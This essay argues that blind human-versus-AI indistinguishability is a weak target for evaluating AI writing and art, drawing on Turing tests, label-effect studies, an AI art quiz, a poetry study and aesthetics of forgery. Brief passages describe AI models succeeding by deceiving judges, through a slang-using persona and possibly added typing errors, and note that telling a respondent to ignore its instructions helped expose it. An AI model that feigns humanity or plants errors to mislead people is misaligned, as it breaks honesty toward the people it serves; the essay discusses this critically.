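# Why blind indistinguishability is a weak target for evaluating AI output

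## What a blind human-versus-AI test is

In a blind human-versus-AI test, people judge work by humans and work by an AI system without knowing which is which. Researchers have run such tests on poems, paintings, short answers and live conversations. When the judges cannot tell the two apart, or like the AI's work as much, people often take the result as proof that the AI is good enough. In this report, *origin* means whether a person, an AI, or both made a work.

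In a single trial, a judge reads two short passages, marked A and B, that tell the same dull story about a quarrel on a bus in Cockney dialect. One comes from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 book of ninety-nine retellings of the story. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other. The experimenter can ask the judge which passage is better or which one a machine wrote.

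Researchers have used both questions. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked about quality. 556 people compared passages in thirty of Queneau's styles and picked the one that better matched the style. The blind group saw no mention of AI. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked about origin. Judges read a short story involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, then two responses to it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. They had to pick out the AI's response in one version of the task and the person's in the other.

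### Detection and preference

Judges may score an AI passage higher than a human one and still be able to tell which is which. Suppose 100 judges read the two Cockney passages without labels and score each from 0 to 10. The human passage averages 6.0 and the AI passage 6.4, and 55 judges score the AI passage higher. The experimenter then reveals that a machine wrote one of the passages and asks which one. Seventy judges answer correctly.

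*Source detection* is how well judges can tell human-made items from AI-made ones. Here they give 70 correct answers, where guessing would give about 50. *Blind preference* is how often judges choose AI work, or how highly they rate it, when they do not know its origin. Here they choose the AI passage 55 times in 100, or rate it 6.4 against 6.0 for the human passage, so they slightly prefer it even though they can usually identify it.

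Conversely, judges might favour one passage by 80 to 20 and still be guessing about its origin, since a clumsy paragraph could come from a tired person or a weak model. So *blind parity*, a result in which judges who do not know the origin rate AI work as highly as human work, or choose it as often, does not show whether they could tell the two apart. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI-generated art, hypothesises separately that judges will do no better than chance at spotting the AI images and that the images will match human work in aesthetic value.

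Liking a work and believing that a person made it tend to go together. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the AI Art Turing Test, an online quiz of 50 pictures, and found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their own favourite. The data cannot show whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it.

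Detection also depends on what the experimenter asks judges to find. Zhao and colleagues measure detection as sensitivity (d'), which separates the ability to tell AI and human responses apart from a habit of favoring one answer. A score of zero means no ability to tell them apart. Against GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, human judges scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's response and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both versions when it was the judge. *Indistinguishable* should therefore be defined for a given set of judges, items and conditions, and it means that those judges cannot tell two kinds of work apart better than chance.

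### No label, true label, reversed label

Now add two more groups of 100 judges to the invented example. One group reads the passages under true labels. The other reads them under *reversed labels*, which present the AI passage as human and the human passage as AI. Their average scores, next to those of the unlabelled group, are these:

| | No label | True label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
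| Human passage | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| AI passage | 6.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The *label effect* is the change in a rating or choice caused by what the experimenter tells judges about a work's origin, while the work stays the same. It must therefore be calculated by comparing ratings within a row. Judges rate the AI passage 7.2 when they think a person wrote it and 5.8 when they think a machine did, a label effect of 1.4 points. For the human passage, the corresponding ratings are 6.8 and 5.4, so the label effect is also 1.4 points.

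The AI passage scored 0.4 points higher than the human passage without labels, but the human passage scored a full point higher with true labels. The labels account for the whole reversal, so the human passage's lead in the true-label column doesn't reflect the writing alone.

The no-label group lets an experimenter measure the bonus for a human label separately from the penalty for an AI label. Compared with no label, the human label raised scores by 0.8 and the AI label lowered them by 0.6. Going from no label to a true label is also the change a magazine would make if it began disclosing which stories a machine wrote. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, people who get no label decide for themselves who made the work. Comparing the true-label and reversed-label groups avoids that problem, but it requires lying to some of the participants.

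Haverals and Martin ran all three conditions. Their human judges chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. They define the label effect as the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 points. Each judge picks one of two passages, so swapping the labels helps one passage and hurts the other, and the 13.7 points combine both effects. (In the invented table, the same swap changes the gap between the passages by 2.8 points, twice the effect on either one.) Their human label also included Queneau's name, so his fame may explain some of the effect. They repeated the experiment with plainer labels and found much the same bias, but only with AI models as the judges.

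### Turing's game and the 30% figure

The idea of testing a machine by hiding it from its judge goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to investigate, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will make the wrong identification as often as before.

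Turing's original proposal uses as its benchmark how often people guess wrong in another game, where a man pretends to be a woman. Turing specified no percentage and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, no duration or number of rounds.

The 30% figure that people now quote comes from a prediction later in the paper. Turing expected that by around the year 2000, computers would play the game well enough that the average questioner, given five minutes, would identify them correctly at most 70% of the time, and so be wrong at least 30% of the time.

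In 2014 the University of Reading treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark, announcing that a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute keyboard conversations. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman had just reached 33% by fooling ten of 30 judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction and treats the percentage and time limit as adjustable by anyone running the test. It also notes that a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, in another very small trial.

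*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) shows how low a 30% bar is. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Paid online participants picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the person in 27% of its games, nearly enough to pass. GPT-4.5 with only brief instructions was picked in 36% of its games overall and would have passed, even though the undergraduates in the study chose the real person over it almost three times in four. Jones and Bergen set their own bar at 50%, the rate that guessing would produce.

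Chance is a more sensible pass mark than 30%, though Turing didn't set that one either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as one of several rival ways to score the game, along with Turing's forecast and the comparison with the man and the woman. It also reports that in 1952 Turing expected a machine to need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted test. Unless he had changed his mind since 1950, that is hard to reconcile with 30% being his pass mark, since he thought machines would reach it by 2000.

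### Questioning a respondent, reading a finished piece

Turing's interrogator holds a conversation, while the judge of the Cockney passages only reads. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains that someone questioning a hidden respondent can choose each question based on the last answer, pursue an inconsistency, or drop a line of questioning that leads nowhere. A reader with a finished essay can't gather any more evidence.

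Schnell gives the limit as a formula. If a text is equally likely to come from a human or a machine, the lowest average error rate that any judge could reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the two sources behave. It is 0 when both produce every possible text with the same probability and 1 when no text could come from both. For a pile of finished essays, TV is whatever it happens to be. Say it is 0.2: even a perfect judge errs 40% of the time. In a live test the interrogator can look for questions that people and machines answer differently. If good questions push TV up to 0.8, the lowest possible error falls to 10%. And since a live interrogator is always free to read from a fixed list, the freedom to adapt can never make the best possible test worse.

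Real judges are much less accurate than the best possible judge. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of live tests to new readers. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, and the readers were right 48.6% of the time. The readers were psychology students and the interrogators were recruited through social media, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. But the readers recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the interrogators did and were less accurate only on the GPT models, which suggests that being unable to ask questions substantially lowered their accuracy.

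A live test still depends on the questions judges ask. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), Finnish judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit, in games that ran from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, were wrong more often than right. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most common approach was small talk. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the respondent to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

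The machine's task also differs. In a live game, its whole task is to pass for a person, and Turing's interrogator never says which player gave the better answers. Jones and Bergen accordingly describe their test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and more narrowly of the ability to deceive. A finished essay or picture usually had some other purpose, such as explaining or pleasing, and judges can say how well it served that purpose.

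### Blinding as a control, indistinguishability as a goal

In most experiments, blinding is a control. Drug trials hide who received the placebo so that hope doesn't affect the results, and blind comparisons of writing hide the author so that prejudice doesn't affect the scores. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 wrote a good Cockney passage has good reason to use the no-label column of the table. For that purpose, whether the judges could guess the origin matters only as a check on the blinding. If 70 of 100 judges can spot the machine, their scores may already include some of the label effect that the experimenter meant to exclude.

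Indistinguishability becomes a *goal* when the developer wants the AI to be mistaken for a human. The developer then treats those 70 correct identifications as a failure and tries to reduce them to 50.

That work need not make the output any better. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 36% of games when it was told to convince them that it was human, and in 73% when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The model had the same knowledge both times. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, typing errors helped give away the human responses, so a developer who wanted to fool those judges would have had a reason to add typing errors to the model's output.

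Both ideas are present in Turing's game, which may be why people confuse them. The separate room and typed answers are a control that keeps physical differences from influencing the interrogator. The goal is for the interrogator to mistake the machine for a person. One of Turing's sample exchanges suggests that this goal can conflict with accuracy. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the hidden player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

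Turing also raised the objection that a machine might do something worth calling thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does turn out to play well. This amounts to saying that success is enough to show thinking, though failure does not disprove it. That is a sound reply about thinking, but it is much less help to someone evaluating AI output, who has to decide what to do with a system whose work is excellent and recognisably not human.

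Most of the argument over blind tests is about the goal, and there are three common positions. Some people think evaluators should hide a work's origin and accept the verdict, because who made a work doesn't affect how good it is. Others think origin is part of a work's value, so a judge who doesn't know who made it can't fully assess it. And some think resemblance to people is the wrong goal, because AI output doesn't need to seem human to be useful and safe, and may be neither even if it does.

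## The case for hiding who made the work

People who defend blind tests argue that if an AI label lowers a work's score, the score reflects the judges' opinion of AI as well as the work, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. They would therefore hide the work's origin so that judges score only the work.

Supporters of blind evaluation also respond to people who say they need no label because AI work is visibly soulless or badly made. They point out that a blind test can check this claim, since people who really see the difference will still see it without the label. If they see it only after reading the label, they weren't seeing it in the work.

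In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the literary critic I. A. Richards describes a similar test, in which students responded to thirteen poems without the authors' names. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, quotes George Orwell's account of the results. The students praised some bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, which one of them compared to Keats, and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought most of them would have revered the sonnet had they known Donne wrote it. He concluded that many lovers of poetry can't tell a good poem from a bad one. A defender of blind tests would add that some of the usual admiration for Donne must come from his name. Both interpretations fit the evidence, and people draw the same two lessons from blind tests of AI.

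### Why scientists blind their judges

In medicine and biology, too, what judges know about the work they are assessing can bias them. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) write in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* that researchers' expectations distort results most when they expect a particular outcome, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. At least the first two conditions apply when someone who dislikes AI scores a poem on how moving it is.

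*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies of how much blinding matters in medical trials. The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons within the same trial, for example where blinded and unblinded assessors both scored the outcomes. Across 83 such trials, knowing who had received the treatment made it look better, multiplying the odds ratio by 0.86 on average. If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome to 0.70 times the odds without it, unblinded assessors would typically have put the figure at about 0.60.

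That distortion is real but not enormous. Pitre and colleagues call the overall effect of blinding modest and rate much of the evidence as low in certainty. Researchers blind their assessors anyway, partly because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical technique reliably corrects for this kind of bias once it has entered the data. Likewise, if the judges of a poetry prize knew which entries came from a machine, the organisers couldn't subtract the prejudice from the scores without knowing how large it was for each judge.

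*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* notes that unblinded assessors often favour the experimental treatment. With AI art, the bias could run in either direction, because knowing that AI made a picture may lead an enthusiast to overrate it and a sceptic to underrate it. Hiding the picture's origin guards against both biases.

### Fifty pictures and 11,000 readers

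In the autumn of 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to mark each of fifty pictures as human or AI. About 11,000 people took part, and he published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024). He had planned on forty pictures, five human and five AI in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. AI art hobbyists then sent him so many good submissions that he expanded the set to 24 human pictures and 26 AI ones.

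The human artists ranged from Domenichino and Gauguin to Basquiat and present-day fantasy illustrators. According to a reply in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, apparently from Alexander, he knew these works were human because they came from famous artists, dated from before 2018, or came from online artists who had shown evidence such as preliminary sketches. The instructions, which the blog Coagulopath reproduces, told readers to use only the naked eye and not to zoom in. Alexander had also cropped some pictures so that their shape wouldn't give them away.

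The median score was 60%, or 30 pictures out of 50, where guessing would give 25. Many errors came from treating old-fashioned painting as human and digital work as AI, although Alexander had warned readers against judging by style. If each style had been split evenly between human and AI pictures, readers would have called 75% of the pictures in nineteenth-century styles human, but only 31% of the digital art. They did worst on Impressionism, where they mistook every AI picture for human work and the only human painting, Gauguin's view of the village of Osny, for AI.

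Readers also named a favourite picture. The two most popular were both AI-made, as were six of the top ten. Alexander wondered whether this was only because readers liked Impressionism, since most of the popular AI pictures were in that style. When he removed all the Impressionist works, the top two pictures were human-made, but AI still made four of the top ten, including the third.

Alexander had asked readers what they thought of AI art on purely artistic grounds, leaving aside questions such as whether it plagiarises human artists. Among the 1,278 who gave it the lowest possible score, the two most popular favourites were still AI pictures, as were half of the top ten. Alexander concluded that even these people preferred AI art when they couldn't see the labels. This overstates the result a little. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that 47% of this group had picked an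 AI favourite, slightly less than AI's 52% share of the pictures. With fifty pictures to choose from, a picture can top the list with very few votes. The overall winner, an AI painting of a riverside café, received only 642 of 9,152. But a weaker claim is enough to support hiding who made the work. Nearly half of the people who gave AI art the lowest score chose an AI picture as their favourite, even though 24 human works were available.

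### How the pictures were chosen, and who could tell

Alexander acknowledged how much his selection shaped the result. He threw out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, and he mostly avoided the glossy "house style" of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He also avoided human pictures with legible text, tangled poses or pop art, because AI couldn't do these well, so they would have marked a picture as human. He concluded that most people have a hard time identifying AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, but that real life usually offers the cues he removed. He also acknowledged that people who hate AI art may be sick of seeing so many bad pictures in the house style, which his test left out.

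Some readers thought this selection spoiled the test. One complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had chosen AI pictures that resembled human art and human pictures that resembled AI art. Another replied that all art is curated, and that anyone who wants to include the average AI image should also include a three-year-old's scribbles. The complaint is fair for source detection, because removing the clues was bound to lower the scores. It is less convincing for the question of which pictures people liked best, because galleries discard bad pictures too, and a person choosing something to hang on the wall cares about the best ones available. Some of the credit for the favourites belongs to the hobbyists who picked their best images, and to Alexander for picking among those.

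A few people could tell the difference much better than the rest. Readers who hated AI art averaged 64%, professional artists 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50. If everyone had a 60% chance of judging each picture correctly, the chance of at least one such score among 11,000 people would be about three in a million. Alexander thought these people might really be able to tell the difference, though some readers had seen some of the pictures before.

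One of his friends, a digital artist who goes by Ilzo, said that the details in a real picture have a logic to them. She objected to an AI painting of a ruined gateway whose ornaments didn't look like anything, even a worn-down version of something, and whose arches trailed off halfway. Human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be, but the AI had filled in nonsense.

This is the test's best evidence against the defenders, since it suggests that some complaints about AI art describe something real. But the blind test provided that evidence, and without it Ilzo's discernment would have been hard to tell from snobbery. The advantage was also small on average. The professional artists who hated AI art got about 34 pictures right, four more than the typical reader, and misjudged 16.

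People who look for a machine's mistakes also find them in human work. Coagulopath's author scored 44 out of 50 and correctly caught an AI cherub with two thumbs on one hand, but also called a river scene AI because its reflections had many mistakes. Charles-François Daubigny painted that scene in 1863. A few readers insisted that the anatomy in a *Mourning of Christ* from 1515 was so bad that it must be AI. Sixty percent took Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* for a machine's work, perhaps because its Greek lettering looks like gibberish if read as English. These readers only suspected a machine, whereas an AI label would have made everyone suspicious before they looked at the picture.

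### ChatGPT against ten poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran the best-known blind test of AI poetry. They took fifty fairly short poems, five each by Geoffrey Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. For each poet, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for a short poem in the same style and, as Davis describes, kept the first five results regardless of quality.

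In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five AI imitations. They identified the origin correctly 46.6% of the time, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), which reports a similar experiment with Czech poems. Over more than 16,000 judgments, that is too far below 50% to be chance. The readers noticed some difference between the two sets and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They called the AI poems human more often than the poets' own, and the five poems they were least likely to call human were all by real poets, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study.

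In the second experiment, a different group of 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told a third of them that a human had written the poems, another third that an AI had, and the rest nothing. The people told nothing rated the AI poems higher. On overall quality, the AI poems averaged 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18. On 13 of the 14 qualities, people told that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings than people told that a human had, regardless of who had actually written them.

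Porter and Machery think the readers preferred the AI poems largely because they were easier to understand. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, the imitation of Plath is plainly about sadness, and the imitations of Dickinson never break their rhyme scheme on purpose, as she sometimes did. Readers complained more often that the human poems made no sense, and may have mistaken difficulty for the incoherence they expected from a machine. The poem they most often took for AI was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire of a newspaper's readers. One participant wrote in capitals that it couldn't have come from someone with feelings.

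Most of these readers knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year at most, and two thirds weren't familiar at all with the poet they were assigned. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts the explanation but thinks the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title is wrong. He found the AI poems staggeringly banal and easy to spot. His rule is to call a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or made of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. This is right about 88% of the time for both AI and human poems. He expects readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. He also noticed that one of the AI "Chaucer" poems was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* and that a "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza of hers, so readers had good reason to call those human.

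The blog Marginal Revolution (2024), which posted the paper's abstract, commented that the poor quality of human taste does little to weaken the result. That is a fair reply if the question is what ordinary readers enjoy. Davis concedes that preferring a cheerful, shallow AI poem to a difficult one by Whitman may be perfectly reasonable. Lasky, the only living poet in the study, was pleased that readers had enjoyed a poem and said she didn't care who wrote it. The reply is much weaker if the claim is that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote as well as Whitman, because these readers may not have been able to judge that.

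Newer models have since surpassed those in both studies. ChatGPT-3.5 was already old in 2024, and Alexander's pictures came from image generators of that year or earlier. But readers' failure to spot AI poems isn't strong evidence that a model is capable. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* summarises a 2017 experiment by Hopkins and Kiela in which readers misattributed 48.6% of the human poems and 53.8% of those from a much more primitive neural network.

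Readers' inexperience was not the whole reason for the result. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), fifty humanities students and graduates compared poems by established poets with poems from an AI that had been through a poetry workshop. They judged the human poems to be human 54% of the time, and the AI poems to be human 52% of the time. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart, but these readers clearly found it hard.

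### What follows if the defenders are right

In the invented Cockney example, readers gave the AI passage 6.4 without a label and 5.8 with a true one. The defenders think the passage is worth 6.4 and the 0.6-point drop measures prejudice. On their view, an editor should treat the drop as a medical researcher would treat an unblinded assessor's error, and the larger the drop, the less anyone should trust ratings from readers who saw a label. Alexander suspects that much of this prejudice is about status. He writes that people revere what is prestigious and sneer at what is new or easy to get, and that neither impulse has much to do with the painting in front of them.

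The argument assumes that the quality of a piece of writing doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the medical analogy tends to hide this assumption. An assessor who lets knowledge of which pill a patient took affect a blood pressure reading has made a mistake, because the reading is meant to measure only the patient's blood pressure. The gap between 6.4 and 5.8 is the same kind of mistake only if the assumption is true. Someone who thinks authorship is part of what makes writing good could accept both numbers and deny that either group was prejudiced.

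A narrower and safer consequence of blind parity is that it removes the objection that AI work is worse to look at or read, at least for the judges and works in the test. Critics who say AI art is simply ugly would have to change their argument. But a person can still reject an AI picture because the developer trained the model on artists' work without permission, or because AI puts illustrators out of a job. Ilzo also complained that AI pictures look good to people who aren't artists but terrible on close inspection, so search results that used to be good now take a lot of sifting. A test that shows people fifty carefully chosen pictures can't measure that problem.

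Defenders of hiding who made the work have to accept the results, whether those favor AI or human work. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, viewers who couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones liked the AI images more. Bowling Green State University (BGSU, 2023) reported the opposite result from a study by Samo and Highhouse. People generally couldn't tell which art was AI-made but still preferred the human art, though they couldn't explain why. Since they mostly didn't know which pictures were which, their preference is hard to attribute to prejudice against AI.

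## The case that knowing the maker is part of judging the work

Critics of blind tests think people look at art partly to find out what someone did and meant. If they are right, a judge who lowers a score after seeing an AI label may be responding sensibly to new information.

### Pictures without their context

Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, replied to the AI Art Turing Test the week the results came out. He accepts the result and doubts he would have scored much above average, but he disputes the conclusion some people drew from it, that AI is creative. He points out that most of the human pictures were compressed files of photographs of paintings. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which most readers took for AI, measures roughly 12 feet by 16 and hangs in the Louvre. The AI pictures were image files from the start, so they lost much less on a screen.

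*The Ambiguity of Artworks*, a guide for researchers who use art in experiments, also warns that showing artworks on a screen is often highly problematic. But the loss may be smaller than Read suggests. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, museum visitors saw the same works as originals and as high-definition reproductions. They gave the originals higher emotion scores, but their aesthetic ratings didn't differ significantly. The reproductions were as large as the originals, though, so the study doesn't show what an Ingres painting loses when it is shrunk to the width of a laptop. Read's complaint also doesn't apply to the quiz's human digital art, where the file is the work.

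Read also thinks the popular AI pictures were kitsch, and that people love kitsch. He calls the winning café scene "art for a dentist's office". A love of kitsch explains the vote without discrediting it, since the quiz asked people for their favourite picture.

The game designer Frank Lantz takes Read's point further in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, where he describes art as a "project" in which each work responds to earlier ones and to its maker's situation. The quiz removed all of that context. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, the economist Scott Sumner argues that if someone in 2025 published a more accurate book on evolution than Darwin's, nobody would call that person a better scientist than Darwin. Similarly, many people can paint a pleasant picture in Monet's style, but Monet had to invent it.

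Lantz concedes that the charge of snobbery has a point, and says that artists such as Andy Warhol spent their careers wrestling with it. He sympathises with people who just want nice pictures to look at, and admits that he hasn't yet found a defence of fine art that would convince sceptics like Alexander.

### What is wrong with a perfect fake

Philosophers were arguing over a similar problem long before image generators existed. If a museum learns that a much-loved painting is a forgery, it may take it down. The paint hasn't changed, so it is hard to say what the painting has lost.

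Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* reports the writer Arthur Koestler's view that someone who would pay a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but wouldn't want a reproduction he couldn't tell from it, is confused or a snob. The philosopher Alfred Lessing partly agreed. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) explains that Lessing separated a picture's aesthetic value from its originality. A modern imitation of Vermeer can be as beautiful as a real one, but it adds nothing new to the history of art. Lessing's argument depends on the premise that aesthetic value lies entirely in what a viewer can see. Anyone who accepts that premise can use a blind test to judge beauty and look up the date to judge originality, so Lessing's argument supports the defenders of blind tests more than their critics.

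*Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* quotes a strict version of the same premise from the philosopher Gregory Currie, in which an original and a copy differ in an aesthetically relevant way only if there is a perceptible difference between them. This version doesn't specify who has to perceive the difference, or after how much practice.

Nelson Goodman built an argument on that gap in 1968. Suppose a viewer can't tell an original from a copy, but laboratory tests have shown which is which. Irvin explains that, in Goodman's view, the two pictures already differ aesthetically for this viewer, because knowing which is which changes how she should look at them. She now has a reason to search for differences, and searching trains her eye. The premise is that there may be a difference to see even if she can't see it today. Goodman never claimed that the copy must be worse.

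Goodman's argument is a good warning about quick tests on untrained judges, such as the readers of the ChatGPT poems. But *Art, Authenticity in*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. His argument is also not enough for critics of blind tests, because an experimenter could train the judges first and then test them blind. If the judges still saw no difference after years of practice, Goodman's reason for caring about origin would be very weak.

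Arthur Danto's argument applies even when two objects look identical. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1974), he imagines paint flung from a centrifuge onto a canvas. By a freak accident, the splat looks exactly like *The Polish Rider*, Rembrandt's painting of a lone horseman. Danto thinks the painting is deep and searching and the splat is neither, because nobody drew the horse in the splat or meant anything by it. He compares the splat to a nest of vipers that happen to coil into the words "Buy Ampex!" He assumes that a thing's meaning depends on how it came about, which nobody can tell just by looking at it.

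Danto's more ordinary example is a man who does a good impression of a crow. He can delight his listeners, but only if they know that he is imitating a crow and that this isn't just how he talks. A blind comparison with a real crow would hide this from them, and so remove the pleasure it was supposed to measure.

However, an image generator differs from a centrifuge. Its pictures resemble Impressionist paintings because a developer trained it on pictures people had made and someone asked it for an Impressionist café. So even if Danto is right that meaning depends on causes, it remains an open question whether AI pictures have the right causes.

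Dutton's account is the most useful to critics of blind tests because he specifies what a judge needs to know. In his example, a listener named Smith is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, though Koestler would have to call him a snob. Smith was admiring speed that he thought was the pianist's, but the engineers had produced it.

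Dutton's premise is that every work of art is partly a performance, and that nobody can appreciate an achievement without knowing what the artist achieved. In many fifteenth-century Italian paintings of the Madonna, convention required a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio solved this by making the cloak smaller and greyer. A viewer who doesn't know the convention sees pleasant colours but not the difficulty he overcame.

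Dutton cares about what the maker achieved, not how famous the maker is. He says some decent stanzas by Keats would need little reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them, because the achievement would be much the same. He doesn't object to machines either, since listeners who know about the engineers can admire the engineering. By the same reasoning, the label "AI" gives a judge of the café picture too little information. The judge should also find out what its prompter, Jack Galler, asked for and how many attempts he threw away. Read notes that Galler and one other person prompted 17 of the quiz's AI pictures, and says that if anyone involved is "good at art", it's them, though he doesn't think they are.

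### Copies made by people

If the preference for human work were only hostility to AI, we would expect people to have been indifferent to a work's history before AI could make art. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments, all using invented scenarios, on how people valued originals and duplicates.

Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and half read that one artist had deliberately copied the other's painting. The first group gave the two paintings similar values. The second group valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity can't explain the difference.

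In the other, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more when the sculptor had worked on it by hand than when machinery had done most of the work. The method made far less difference for the furniture. In *The duality of art*, Newman (2013) adds that people valued an authorised reproduction much more when the artist had made it than when the artist's assistant had. He thinks people value both the creative act and physical contact with the artist, as if some of the artist's essence rubbed off on the object.

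A recent dislike of AI can't easily explain the whole preference, because the copyist and the assistant in these experiments were both human. But people were estimating a price, and someone who doesn't care about originals may still know that collectors pay more for them. The preference also varies with culture. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* found that the extra value people gave an original painting over a duplicate differed significantly between the United States and India.

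*Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that AI art loses value because it breaks the link between an object and an artist's body and intentions. For poems, only the part about intentions seems to apply. People read Whitman's poems in copies he never touched, so physical contact is also a poor explanation for how people react to AI writing.

None of this shows that people are right to care who made a work. The belief that an artist's essence passes into a bronze looks like magical thinking. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if the belief starts as magical thinking, it doesn't clearly lead people to misjudge art. That may be right, but a critic of blind tests would do better to rely on reasons that don't involve essences.

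### An apology and a dishwasher manual

A man misses his sister's wedding and sends her a graceful apology. She learns that he had a chatbot write it and sent it without reading it. The words are the same, but the apology is now worth very little, because she wanted to know that her brother was sorry. If she learned that a chatbot had written her dishwasher manual, she might check the instructions more carefully, but once the dishwasher worked, she would have no further reason to care who wrote them.

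Knowing the maker is part of judging a work if someone who had checked everything about the object would still need to know who made it. A reader who had checked the manual wouldn't, because its origin is only a clue to whether the instructions are right. A blind test can therefore show which of two manuals is better. It can't show the sister which of two apologies to accept, because she could study the wording at length without learning whether her brother meant it.

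Knowing who wrote a piece of testimony matters less once the reader can check the claim. A hotel review saying that the rooms are quiet is useful because the reviewer slept there. A machine could write the same sentence, and it might be true, but a traveller deciding whether to book would have no guest's experience to rely on. After a night in the hotel, she can judge the noise for herself.

Effort is a weaker reason for considering the maker than it first appears. Irvin imagines a painter who is losing her sight and has to work through a small magnifying glass, remembering the parts of the canvas she can't see. Two areas of the finished picture don't match in style. People who knew about her eyesight would admire her more and blame her less, but the mismatch would still be a flaw. Credit for the painter doesn't automatically make the painting better, which is a problem for Dutton, who moves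 rather easily from crediting the artist to praising the work.

Accountability matters even for the manual. If a wrong instruction floods the kitchen, the owner wants a manufacturer who has to answer for it. But the manufacturer can answer for text that a machine wrote, just as the brother could have read the chatbot's draft, decided that he meant every word and signed it. In an earlier paper, *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (2005), Irvin argues that artists count as authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for the aims they pursue in their work. If so, it matters more whether somebody chose the aims of an AI picture than whether a machine placed the colours.

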